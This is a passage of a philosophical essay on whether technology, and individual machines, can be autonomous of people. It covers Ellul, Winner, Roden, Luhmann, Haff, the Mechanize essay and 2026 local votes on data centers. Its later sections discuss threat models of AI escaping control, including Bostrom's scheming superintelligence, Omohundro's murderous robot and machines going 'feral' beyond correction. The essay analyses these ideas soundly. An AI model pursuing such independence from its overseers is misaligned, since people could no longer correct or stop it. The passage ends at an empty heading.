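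The sober passages deserve more weight because they fit the mechanism he describes, while the dramatic ones add nothing to it. On this reading, he describes a pattern in human conduct in which people choose methods by their efficiency, solve the resulting problems with more methods, and treat the outcome as its own justification. Languages change in a similar way. No speaker decides how English pronunciation will shift, and none can stop it alone, but the change consists only of what speakers do.

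"Laws" of this sort would be unlike the law of gravity. When Ellul turns to economics, he writes that it is useless to speak of laws and that he is looking for a logic internal to the facts. Some supposed laws may actually be demands. In 1963 L. Sedov, who headed a Soviet commission on interplanetary research, declared that no force could stop the exploration of space. *The Technological System* quotes him as typical, and later observes that "you can't stop progress" really means that we have to take part in it. Because Sedov helped lead the research, his statement is partly a forecast and partly a refusal to consider stopping.

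Many readers nevertheless took Ellul to be making the stronger claim. In *The Technological System*, he complains that critics attacked him for saying that technology is absolutely autonomous, which he had never said. He compares technology to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it likes but is still not a colony. He accepts that political decisions and economic crises affect technology, and that a government can even halt its progress, but he insists that such a government will lose in the end.

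A summary of *The Technological Society* by the reference publisher EBSCO goes well beyond this. It describes people as powerless before technique, unable to ignore it, let alone reverse it. But in his foreword to the American edition, Ellul made his forecast conditional on people failing to resist. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* considers it unjust and superficial to call him a doomsayer, given his other writings and commitments. That is fair, although Ellul is partly to blame for the misunderstanding because he wrote that technique "reigns alone".

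The weaker claim is easier to believe but harder to test. If a government stops a technology and prospers, Ellul can say that the government's ruin is still to come. Historical cases would be evidence against the claim only if he specified what kind of ruin he expects and how soon.

### Heidegger and the way things appear

Unlike Ellul, with whom critics often group him, Heidegger does not describe a mechanism by which technology grows. His essay *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) begins with what he calls the "instrumental and anthropological" definition of technology as a means to an end and a human activity. Heidegger grants that this definition is correct but denies that it captures what technology essentially is. He thinks the essence of modern technology is a way in which things are revealed to people.

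One of Heidegger's examples is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years and let it remain a river, but a hydroelectric plant makes it appear as a supplier of water pressure. In the same way, an airliner on a runway appears as something on standby for transport. He calls this way of revealing *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing".

Enframing concerns how things appear to people before they choose what to do, so it differs from a pattern in conduct. It is also not a machine or a collection of machines, so it can hardly be a self-moving entity. The philosopher David Roden distinguishes Ellul from Heidegger along these lines in *In and Out of Control*. Ellul gives a naturalistic account of the conditions under which technique displaces other values, so one can check it against actual societies. Heidegger's account concerns people's relation to Being, and no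 survey of engineers or governments could confirm or refute it.

Heidegger thought that people had not invented technology's way of revealing the world and could not simply decide to abandon it, but he denied that technology was a fate with an unalterable course. He also connected the wish to master technology with the habit of thinking of it as a means. He did not predict that machines would escape their makers, and his view is compatible with control in the ordinary sense. Engineers could run a dam on the Rhine perfectly while they and everyone else saw the river only as a source of power.

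### Ends that people change to fit the means

Winner shares Ellul's interest in how means affect ends, but attributes much of the effect to particular large systems. His *technological imperative* is the requirement that people supply whatever a technology needs to work. Someone who wants to drive needs roads, fuel, mechanics and traffic laws as well as a car. This requirement applies only while people want to drive, but it becomes harder to escape as other things come to depend on driving. A town that has built its shops miles from its houses cannot easily give up cars, even if most residents dislike them.

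Winner uses *reverse adaptation* to mean adjusting ends to suit the available means. People normally choose a tool to suit a purpose, but those in charge of a large system may look for purposes that suit the system. After the Moon landings, for example, NASA had rockets, launch sites and engineers whose original task was complete, and it needed new missions to justify keeping them. An organisation with enough influence can also lobby the officials who are supposed to set its goals, or persuade the public to want what it already produces.

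Reverse adaptation is a problem for the idea that control means getting the outcome one wants. If people come to want whatever a system provides, they get what they want without directing anything. It therefore matters whose wants change, and how. A family that buys a computer to do its accounts and discovers a love of writing has lost nothing. It is different when managers replace the goals the public set for them with ones that keep their equipment busy.

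On Winner's account, technology is only semi-autonomous. People build large systems, work in them and can close them, but the systems limit which decisions are practical and influence the aims people bring to them. Winner doesn't need to posit anything beyond the organisations, their equipment and the people involved. His interest in the subject goes back to the University of California at Berkeley, where in December 1964 he heard a speaker urge students to put their bodies upon the gears of "the machine" and make it stop. The speaker wanted the people who ran and owned the machine to get the message.

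Even if identifiable people run the machine, replacing them may change little. Winner's two ideas explain why: the new managers inherit the same equipment, budgets and obligations. Ellul makes a similar point in *The Technological System*, citing the social critic Ivan Illich's view that changing the ruling team is not a revolution. Winner's version is easier to check, because an organisation's records may show whether it acquired its equipment to meet a goal or found the goal afterwards, whereas no records could settle whether technique as a whole is no longer under human direction.

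### A process that carries no values of its own

Roden's *In and Out of Control* criticizes Ellul's claim that technique has an essence. Ellul does make this claim. He writes that the technical phenomenon is "a single essence despite the extreme diversity of its appearances", and that technique modifies whatever it touches while staying the same. Roden separates the theory into an account of this essence, which Ellul explains in terms of efficiency, and an account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous, and argues that the two accounts are incompatible.

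Techniques can spread and accumulate only if people can repeat them outside the settings where they began. In Ellul's own example, both statisticians and businesses used machines that read perforated cards, and the businesses had to reorganise their offices around them. A statistician might call such a machine efficient because it makes fewer errors, and a business because it saves wages. To spread as widely as Ellul's theory requires, a technique must be able to serve more than one such standard of efficiency, but if it can, it does not carry a single standard into each new setting.

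Roden replaces the essence with a theory of copying, based on the philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea of iterability. A written word is a word only because people can repeat it in new contexts, where its meaning may change. Roden thinks techniques are repeatable in a similar way, but that each depends on particular mechanisms to reproduce it. For instance, a craft that masters teach to apprentices dies out if the apprentices stop coming, while a computer file needs only a machine that can copy it. On this view, the things that spread are practices and designs, so Roden has even less need than Ellul for an entity called technique.

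This revision keeps much of the process Ellul describes but drops its uniform direction. Techniques may still accumulate beyond anyone's control, but Roden sees no grounds for saying that they entail a particular set of values. One can therefore accept that technology causes its own growth without accepting that efficiency must displace every other ideal. In Feenberg's terms, technology's development could be autonomous even if substantivism were false.

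A process that favours no particular values might still lead to outcomes that nobody wanted, and these would be harder to anticipate than if the process always increased efficiency. Roden argues that the revised theory rests on assumptions weak enough to be plausible, but he concludes only that technical processes *may* be uncontrollable. Whether any actual process is uncontrollable depends on how people copy its techniques and whether anyone can interrupt the copying.

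### Technology as a self-referring system

Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, defends a stronger kind of independence. He draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who divided modern society into systems such as law, the economy and the mass media. Luhmann called these systems *autopoietic*, or self-producing, because each generates its next operations from its own earlier ones and cannot import them from outside. Each also sorts the world by its own pair of terms, which for the legal system are legal and illegal.

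Luhmann did not count technology among these systems. As Lovasz explains, he regarded it as a way of closing off a chain of causes and effects, so that people can control the process, plan the resources and locate errors. He made a partial exception for "high technology", whose causal connections are opaque and whose risks people discover only by using it. People then contain the risks with further technology, such as the safety systems of a nuclear power station.

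Lovasz calls this a "moderate autonomy" thesis. It closely resembles self-augmentation, and he overstates it in a similar way when he writes that the solution is always technical, since a government can also close the power station. He mentions another limited version, in which only cyberspace is becoming a self-organising system.

Lovasz's own proposal goes further. It draws on André Reichel, who argued that technology has its own pair of terms, "work" and "fail". On this view, people are components of the technological system but not its prime movers. Lovasz considers the objection that technical objects get their objectives from outside. Reichel answers that engineers can only "irritate" technology, or react to operations that begin inside it.

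This answer protects the theory by making it very hard to refute. If thinking of a new design, arguing for it and testing it all still count as reactions to technology's own operations, then nothing an engineer did could count as steering. The proposed distinction between working and failing is also a problem, because people need a purpose in mind to draw it. For example, a lock that opens with a hairpin fails for its owner but works for a burglar.

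Luhmann's vocabulary also makes it easier than it sounds to establish that technology is independent of people. He held that society consists of communications and that human beings belong to its environment. Law and the economy are independent of people in this sense too, yet parliaments amend laws and central banks change interest rates, often with roughly the results they intended. The theory therefore does not imply that technology is out of control, although "autonomous from human beings" suggests this in its everyday sense.

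Lovasz also attributes to Ellul a stronger view than Ellul held, that technology is "genuinely autonomous, autopoietic and even sovereign", and proposes to set aside Ellul's humanist value judgments. Ellul used the comparison with a sovereign state to show that autonomy has limits. His humanism is also hard to set aside, because he thought technique gets its authority from people who have come to believe in it. Lovasz comes closer than Ellul, Winner or Roden to positing an independent entity, but people are still components of his system.

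## Does the history of technology show that people cannot steer it?

Ellul predicted that any government that halts technical progress will lose in the end, but he gave no date. We can use history to test a claim like this only if we know which events would count against it, and that depends on whether the claim is about autonomy or determinism.

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops along a fixed path and that this path shapes society. (Feenberg's table used "determinism" more narrowly, for the view that technology is neutral and develops autonomously.) Calling technology as a whole autonomous means that people do not direct its development, whether or not its path is fixed. Son explains that, on this view, technology evolves on its own terms, much as living things do, but not in a wholly deterministic way. The evolution of the horse, for example, could have gone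 differently even though nobody directed it.

People may control the course of a technology even when that course is predictable. If every town along a river builds its bridge at the narrowest point, an outsider could have predicted the sites, but each town still has the bridge it wanted.

If two societies had the same knowledge but developed different technologies, that would be evidence against a fixed path of technological development. The idea that technology shapes society would be weaker if two societies adopted the same technology and stayed very different. Neither finding would refute autonomy, because the differences might come from accidents or many uncoordinated choices. The best evidence against autonomy would be cases where people deliberately changed a technology's course and were not later forced to abandon the change, while the best evidence for it would be determined attempts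 that failed even though the people making them had enough authority.

### Shaping a technology without steering it

The history of the bicycle mentioned earlier comes from a 1987 study by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, which Son summarises. In the nineteenth century, the modern design competed with one that had a large front wheel, and won once people wanted a bicycle for transport rather than for sport. This is good evidence that technology does not follow a fixed path, but weaker evidence against autonomy, because nobody in this account set out to redirect the bicycle. The design changed because many people changed their minds about what a bicycle was for.

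MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* describes a more deliberate case. Household refrigerators could have burned natural gas, but the article attributes their electric motors to the power industry's influence over consumers decades ago. If that is right, the power industry steered refrigeration, rather than the people who bought the refrigerators.

Environmental law is harder for Ellul to explain. In *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, Hanks and Hanks (2015) ask how technology can be out of control if the American environmental movement achieved so much. After Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her book on pesticides, in 1962, the United States created the Environmental Protection Agency and passed the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts. Campaigners and legislators deliberately changed what industry did.

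Ellul could reply that much of the remedy was more technology. Hanks and Hanks give the example of acid rain, which people tackled by fitting scrubbers to power station chimneys and trading pollution permits. This fits his account of self-augmentation, but it is not a failure of control. The campaigners wanted cleaner air, and a scrubber that delivers it serves their purpose even if it adds to the technology in use.

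### Whether single cases can count against the thesis

Hanks and Hanks defend Ellul more broadly. They write that any particular development could have gone otherwise; for example, nothing required the personal computer industry to grow up around San Jose. But they argue that such accidents happen within a larger tendency that no person or group controls. Son makes the same reply about the bicycle, and says that technological development as a whole is "always geared toward increased levels of technology or artifice".

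Technology as a whole could be autonomous even if people have steered particular technologies, just as a population can grow even though some of its members die. But population growth can be measured, and defenders of the autonomy thesis rarely say what they would measure. They could use the amount of energy that machines consume, or how often societies abandon a technology without replacing it. Without such a measure, the thesis cannot be tested, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as an exception.

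By most such measures, the amount of technology probably grows every century. That growth would confirm the tendency, but it would also occur if people simply kept wanting more of what technology provides. It is no evidence for the thesis's further claim that people could not change the tendency if they tried. Son himself makes this inability conditional. He writes that the argument remains strong as long as people let technology dominate their lives without critical reflection, which a firm believer in human control could accept.

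### Inventions made more than once

The case that technology follows a fixed path relies heavily on inventions that several people made independently. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) collects examples. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones, Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. The essay also quotes the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the dominant pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need special explanation.

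These examples support Ellul's view that inventors are replaceable. They are weaker evidence that a different society would have invented the same things, because the inventors in each pair drew on much the same science and worked in similar economies. Isolated societies are a better test. Barnett and colleagues write that when Hernán Cortés reached the New World in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years, yet both peoples had irrigation, street grids, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies. The essay concludes that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

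In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but used no carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows. He adds that the Greeks built a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

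The wheel suggests that societies may converge on an invention and still use it differently. That counts against the claim that everyone develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. It does not show that the Maya steered their technology, since Drago has no evidence that anyone decided to keep carts off the roads. Simultaneous invention is similarly limited as evidence that people cannot steer technology. It makes an invention's arrival predictable, but people may afterwards ban the invention, subsidise it or use it only in toys.

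### Momentum

The historian of technology Thomas Hughes thought that people have less power over a technology as it ages. They can decide the scope and design of a young system, but as it matures it becomes bound up with the society around it and harder to redirect, which he called technological momentum. American cities that grew up with the car differ visibly from those that grew up before it, and they cannot easily change to the older form.

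The metaphor of momentum is apt, but it weakens the case for autonomy. A heavy lorry has a great deal of momentum, yet its driver can stop it by braking early enough. People can also identify what gives a technical system its momentum. Owners of fossil-fuel plants, for example, want to recover their investments, which a rapid move to renewable energy would make worthless. A government that understands this can compensate the owners or wait for the plants to wear out. Both options are possible, though both are expensive and waiting may be dangerous.

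Momentum is still a serious problem for control, because controlling a technology requires being able to correct it as well as start it. People often discover a technology's harmful effects only after using it widely, when it is hardest to correct.

### The technosphere

The Earth scientist Peter Haff makes the much stronger claim that people started what he calls the *technosphere* but no longer control it. The technosphere is the worldwide network of power grids, factories, farms, cities, governments and other large systems, together with all their parts, including tractors, office memos and humans. Haff regards it as a geological phenomenon with quasi-autonomous dynamics, which may follow a physical principle such as the tendency to produce entropy at the maximum rate. He argues that people have lost control because individuals are too small to affect something on that scale.

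Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, accept that existing infrastructure severely constrains what people can do, but find at best mixed evidence that technology follows dynamics totally independent of human intentions. They object that Haff makes the wrong comparison. Individuals have little direct influence on the global energy system, but they can influence governments and other institutions, which can in turn influence that system. Donges and colleagues call this indirect capacity *macro-agency*. It comes from individuals acting through networks, and it has its own rules and rigidities. An electorate similarly has a say in who governs, even though a single voter almost never decides an election.

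They also object that Haff's technosphere does not allow for people thinking about their situation and changing their behaviour as a result. A theory about society can even become false because people believed it and acted to prevent what it predicted.

They also argue, less convincingly, that if Haff were right, efforts to meet goals such as the United Nations' targets for sustainable development would be futile. That would be unwelcome, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. His definition is a better reason to doubt him. If governments and people are parts of the technosphere, then a law against pollution is one of its own operations, and nothing anyone does could count as controlling it from outside. Reichel's theory of technology as a self-producing system had the same fault.

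### The Mechanize essay and restraint

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue in their essay that full automation is inevitable. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They cite several barriers that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

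Barnett and colleagues also discuss technologies that societies have restrained. They attribute the limits on nuclear power to the availability of substitutes such as coal and gas. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation. They claim that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

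Drago objects that this narrows the original claim and makes it unfalsifiable, because people can always say afterwards that an abandoned technology must not have been decisive. The charge is fair if they judge decisiveness by the outcome, but they can instead judge it beforehand by how much the technology would cost to replace, how soon it would bring benefits, and whether rivals would gain by keeping it. The narrower claim then predicts that restraint will succeed only with technologies that are not decisive by these criteria.

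Japan fits this prediction. Firearms reached the country in 1543, and its rulers later suppressed them because they threatened the samurai's position. According to Hanks and Hanks, the policy worked while Japan was isolated, and the country returned to making guns in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers seemed a threat. They take this to show that a society can retreat from a technology, but that the tendency towards progress persists. But the policy gave the rulers what they wanted for generations, and it ended because armed rivals they did not govern arrived.

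Donges and colleagues mention two modern cases, the global ban on CFCs and Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power. CFCs were refrigerants and spray propellants that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut them in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later agreed to phase them out almost entirely. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and because almost every country joined, few could gain by staying out. Some of the substitutes warmed the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too. Ellul would recognise the pattern of one technical solution creating the need for another, but in this case people noticed the new problem and acted to correct it.

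Germany got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000, when its government agreed with the power companies to phase it out. Parliament extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed the extension after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. Other sources of power made this possible, as the essay would predict. The decision applied only to Germany, and neighbouring France still gets most of its electricity from reactors.

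The narrower claim holds up fairly well, but it no longer supports the image of the stream, because people can change the conditions on which restraint depends. Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it for years before it could compete, and so created a substitute for fossil fuels that now rivals them on cost. Treaties can similarly reduce rivalry by assuring each country that the others will hold back too.

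Governments have limited the number and use of nuclear weapons, which the essay treats as the true test, but have not managed to get rid of them. The weapons have no substitute, and international efforts did not stop several countries from acquiring them. But the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

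In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit complains that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could become better coordinated and then choose among the available technologies. A commenter answers that such a change might take 100 or 500 years, while the problem of AI will arrive in 10 to 50. Past cases cannot settle this disagreement about speed. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can coordinate on one problem without first becoming a unified civilisation, but that problem was much easier than AI.

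Delay also matters more than the image of the stream suggests. Another commenter notes that a driver can stop a car by braking gently or by hitting a wall, and that the difference matters to the passengers. Barnett and colleagues want to speed up automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and other benefits sooner. If its timing is worth influencing for that reason, it may also be worth influencing for others. *Human agency at stake*, a later contribution to the debate, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what reduces human agency.

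### Voters and data centers

More recently, voters have tried to steer technology through local measures on data centers, which run AI and most other online services. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) counts 41 such measures in ten American states on 3 November 2026 and reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count by the elections website Ballotpedia for all of 2026, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went against the industry.

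Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives. It also cites an estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The estimate comes from a group called Data Center Resistance, whose name suggests that it opposes the companies, but their defeat would be significant even if their spending advantage were much smaller. Winner worried that large organisations can persuade the public to want what they supply, and in these votes the companies and their allies failed to do so.

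The data center votes were local, and many of the measures only cap or pause construction, although The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) carried a headline that all ten states had voted to ban data centers. Several measures apply only to projects above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or only for a set period, such as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, bans for ten years any facility that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

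Projects already under way have the kind of momentum Hughes described. According to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026), voters in Piqua banned data centers above 25 megawatts a year after city commissioners approved a $1 billion data center for Meta, and the city could not say whether the ban affected Meta's project. In nearby Urbana, a developer sued over earlier restrictions and offered the city $50 million to settle. If the city keeps fighting the suit, it could owe more than $100 million in damages. The National Law Review notes that state law often protects projects that already have approval.

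Developers can also go elsewhere. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) reports that the planning commission in Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 in May against advancing a proposed data center on city land. In June the federal government approved a data center on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. West Virginia has exempted certified data centers from local zoning and noise rules, so towns there could do little to copy those in Ohio. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found before the election that bans were mostly in metropolitan areas, while new facilities were increasingly going to rural ones. Developers might also leave a state entirely. In *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (WVXU, 2026), Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade association, hoped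 that possible statewide rules in Ohio would not be so strict that they drove developers to other states.

National figures suggest that local restrictions had stopped little construction before the vote. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on an October audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm expected delays to only about 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums, in three projects. Most moratoriums did not cover the relevant site, permit or dates. The audit left out a pause in Texas, which is a large omission.

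Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to count new construction. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter, but October was the second-biggest month on record. About 58 gigawatts were under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating. All these starts came before the election, so they cannot measure its effect.

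The elections for governor may matter more than the local measures. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* finds that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. A developer can avoid a town's ban by moving a few miles, but it may have to find power and land in another state to avoid a statewide pause. However, the governors have promised pauses and new rules rather than bans, and some will need approval from legislatures that the other party controls.

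Whether the voters have gained control depends on what they wanted. People who wanted no more large data centers in Piqua may well get that, even if the centers are built elsewhere. Voters who hoped to slow the growth of AI, or to reduce the industry's total use of power and water, need construction to fall nationally. A month after the vote, it is too early to know whether construction will fall.

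### From single cases to technology as a whole

Towns that refuse data centers control what is built on their own land, but if each project moves to another town, they do not control how many data centers the country builds. Similarly, Japan's rulers could suppress guns at home but not abroad. Controlling a technology locally therefore does not amount to controlling it overall. But a local failure does not mean control is lost, because a larger authority may succeed where a smaller one could not. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because it covered almost every place where a company could have kept making CFCs.

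To limit technology as a whole, a comparable authority would have to cover the whole world and every kind of technique. No such authority exists, and we cannot infer from the historical cases what it could do. The cases do count against the claims that no society can give up a useful technology and that attempts at restraint always fail quickly. They are all compatible with Ellul's larger claim that technology as a whole keeps growing whatever people do about its parts. But they don't confirm it, since no group with the power to limit technology as a whole has ever tried to do so and failed.

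The cases are also a poor sample for estimating how often steering works. Historians write about dramatic bans and failures, while a technology that nobody funded, or that a company quietly dropped after a complaint, leaves few records. A list of famous failures like the one in the Mechanize essay may therefore make technology look harder to steer than it is. The cases could also make steering look easier than it is, because some apparent successes may involve technologies that would have died out anyway.

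## Could a machine exist and act independently of people?

Nobody has authority over technology as a whole, so it is hard to test whether technology would keep developing if people tried to stop it. A single machine is easier to examine. It can be independent of people in four ways, and it may have one kind without the others. *Independence of origin* means that people did not bring the machine into being. *Independence of continued existence* means that it would last without them. *Independence of operation* means that it works without their intervention, and *independence of ends* means that it has aims people did not give it. Independence of operation is close to instrumental autonomy, while the other three are forms of ontological autonomy.

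NASA's space probe Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, has these kinds of independence to different degrees. It has no independence of origin, because people designed and built it. Its operation is partly independent. A radio signal takes about a day to reach it, so its computers have to respond to some faults before engineers learn of them, but the engineers still send it commands and have repaired its software from Earth. Its ends have always come from people, who sent it to Jupiter and Saturn and later assigned it to study the space beyond the planets. It needs almost nothing from people to last, and will keep drifting after its generator can no longer power the radio, probably for longer than humans exist.

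An AI model in a data center is nearly the opposite. It may work for hours without instructions, but it stops if the power fails or its owner no longer pays for the electricity.

### What it means for artefacts to depend on minds

If everyone on Earth died tomorrow, Voyager 1 would keep its shape and its course, but it is less obvious that it would still be a space probe. Metaphysicians who call artefacts *mind-dependent* mean that an artefact would not exist, or would not be the kind of thing it is, without somebody's thoughts or intentions.

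The philosopher Risto Hilpinen held that an artefact has an author, and that its existence and some of its properties depend on the author's intention to make a thing of a certain kind. Sawdust is not an artefact in this sense, because the carpenter who produces it intends to make something else, such as a table. Amie Thomasson adds that the intention must largely succeed, and that the maker must have a largely correct idea of the kind of thing being made. Lynne Rudder Baker held that an artefact's function is essential to it and comes from its makers' intentions. She thought that a world without intentions would contain no artefacts, but denied that this makes artefacts any less real than rocks.

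Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, finds a similar view in Aristotle. An oak has a source of growth and change within itself, but a bed does not. A bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart, someone has to put it back together. Fourie applies this to AI systems, whose ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them. Such a system has several layers, with hardware serving as material for a model and the model as material for a service. People can impose different ends at each layer, and these ends may conflict.

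Thomasson also distinguishes between depending on people historically and depending on them constantly. Banknotes depend on people constantly, because they would be just paper if nobody accepted them. On the accounts above, an artefact such as a hammer needs its maker's intention only to come into existence, so Voyager 1 could outlast humanity and still be a space probe. In later work, Thomasson also tied many artefacts to public norms about how to treat them, which would make their dependence on people last longer. If a machine's dependence is only historical, it concerns the machine's origin and leaves open whether anyone can still repair, stop or redirect it.

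An artefact can meet these conditions even if a machine designed it. In 2006 NASA flew small satellites with an antenna designed by an evolutionary program, which tested many shapes and kept the best. The antenna looked like a bent paper clip, and no engineer had imagined it. But engineers had specified certain properties for the antenna and built the design the program produced, so it was still the product of their successful intention to make an antenna.

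Suppose instead that a machine designs and builds a device for a purpose nobody gave it. If the machine has intentions, the device is an artefact and depends on a mind, though not a human one. If the machine has no intentions, the device is not an artefact on Hilpinen's account, and is more like sawdust, an unintended by-product, than like a table. In either case, the device is connected to human intentions only through the people who made the machine. The fact that artefacts depend on minds therefore does not guarantee that every product of technology will depend on people.

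### Sociotechnical blindness

Another reason to doubt that machines could be independent is that people are involved at every stage. In *AI Anxiety* (2017), Johnson and Verdicchio attribute much of the fear of AI to *sociotechnical blindness*, a failure to see the people and institutions that create, deploy and maintain AI programs and give their operations meaning. They see this blindness in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a superintelligent AI that plans in secret and then attacks humanity. They write that imagining such an AI managing without people is like imagining a global stock exchange where bots keep trading although nobody wants money any more and there are no companies behind the shares.

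The comparison works for a stock exchange because shares are like banknotes. If nobody owned companies or wanted money, the bots' messages would no longer be trades. The comparison works less well for machines with physical effects. A robot mower in an abandoned suburb would still cut the grass, even with nobody there to give the activity meaning. It would need people for electricity and repairs, since it would stop when its battery ran down or its blade broke. The fact that people provide these now does not settle the engineering question of whether machines could ever provide them for themselves.

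Johnson and Verdicchio also ask who put the knife in the hand of Omohundro's murderous chess robot. They answer, as before, that people must have built it with the means to kill, or at least given it the tools to acquire such skills.

This shows that people must figure in the history of any such robot, but not that they can still control it. In 1859 a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting. Their descendants spread across much of the continent, and no government has managed to get rid of them. Human origin implies continuing human control only if the makers, or somebody after them, keep the ability to stop or change what they made, which is true of a hammer but not of everything people have started.

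Johnson and Verdicchio do not make this inference. They accept that people can lose control of AI whose limits are poorly set, and that the more people depend on it, the worse the consequences of switching it off will be. They conclude that we should worry about the people who invest in AI, design it and decide when it is ready, rather than about the software. That worry is no smaller, and they say that fear is justified.

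They also complain that stories about superintelligence skip the many steps that would lead to it. At each step, people will have to decide what to fund, what to build and where to use it, so the nature of computation does not determine the future. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the outcome is fixed, although many separate decisions can still lead to a result that nobody chose.

AI agents have changed these decisions since 2017. A person who gave an agent the means for a harmful act may have decided only to let it use a computer. AI also does some of the work that once required people at every step. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. It also describes an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably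 supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem in a combined total of more than 800 hours.

People chose that problem and set up the experiment, so the agents' work still had a human origin, but nobody chose each step for them.

### Leaving the human network

David Roden, the philosopher who criticised Ellul's idea that technique has an essence, has tried to define when a technology would no longer need people. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) starts from the network that people form with their languages, cities, animals and machines, which he calls the Wide Human. A thing is *wide human* if it depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes to it to some degree. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and domesticated animals all qualify. So do people, who are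 also *narrowly* human because they belong to the species *Homo sapiens*.

Cities and financial markets depend on people as an animal depends on its vital organs, but people also depend on the network. For example, nobody is born knowing how to divide large numbers. We learn the method, and the numerals it relies on, from other people.

Roden next defines a *wide human descendant* as anything that a technical process produces from some part of the network or from an earlier descendant. A machine designed by a machine therefore still descends from people, however many generations of machines lie between them. But a descendant can leave the network by going "feral", which means becoming able to function and replicate outside it. Roden's *disconnection thesis* is that leaving the network through technical change makes a descendant posthuman, whatever it is made of and whether or not it is better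 than us.

The argument about the robot's knife is incomplete because it does not separate descent from membership. A feral machine would have people in its history, like any other machine, but would no longer need them.

However, the definition of "wide human" excludes some things that depend on people. A computer worm that spreads through the internet relies on machines that people maintain but contributes nothing to them, so strictly speaking it is not wide human, even though it would disappear if people switched their computers off. Roden's idea of going feral deals with the worm better, because something must be able to function without the network to go feral, and the worm cannot.

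In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) pays more attention to ends, saying that a posthuman would plausibly have to be able to acquire purposes that people had not set. He also limits disconnection to agents, because otherwise every discarded phone would become posthuman when it lost its human function. An agent here needs only some *functional autonomy*, the capacity to use its surroundings to maintain itself, and need not be rational or follow anyone's norms. Voyager 1 will not qualify even if it outlasts everyone who could send it a command, because it will do nothing to keep itself going.

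A machine can meet either the 2013 or the 2018 condition without meeting the other. A mining machine on an asteroid might repair and copy itself without any help from people, and still dig for the metal they had sent it to find. It would have gone feral without acquiring new ends. A program running entirely on rented servers might pursue purposes of its own, but it could not keep running without the network.

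Roden doubts that anyone could predict a disconnection. Nobody can be sure which technology will be capable of disconnecting until somebody builds it, and the morally important effects of a disconnection may appear only as it happens. By 2018 he thought his thesis did not even provide a way to recognise a disconnection when it happened, since some agents might be too strange for people to identify as agents.

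In the 2013 essay, Roden concludes that people have an interest in making or becoming posthumans, because they could not evaluate posthumans otherwise. Learning this way is risky because control includes the ability to correct a result, and people may have no means of correcting something that functions and copies itself without them. Roden responds to the objection that we should be cautious by arguing that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any technological decision, including giving a technology up. This is a good argument against the strictest rule, but not against a narrower one that forbids only technologies nobody could withdraw.

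### How close present systems are

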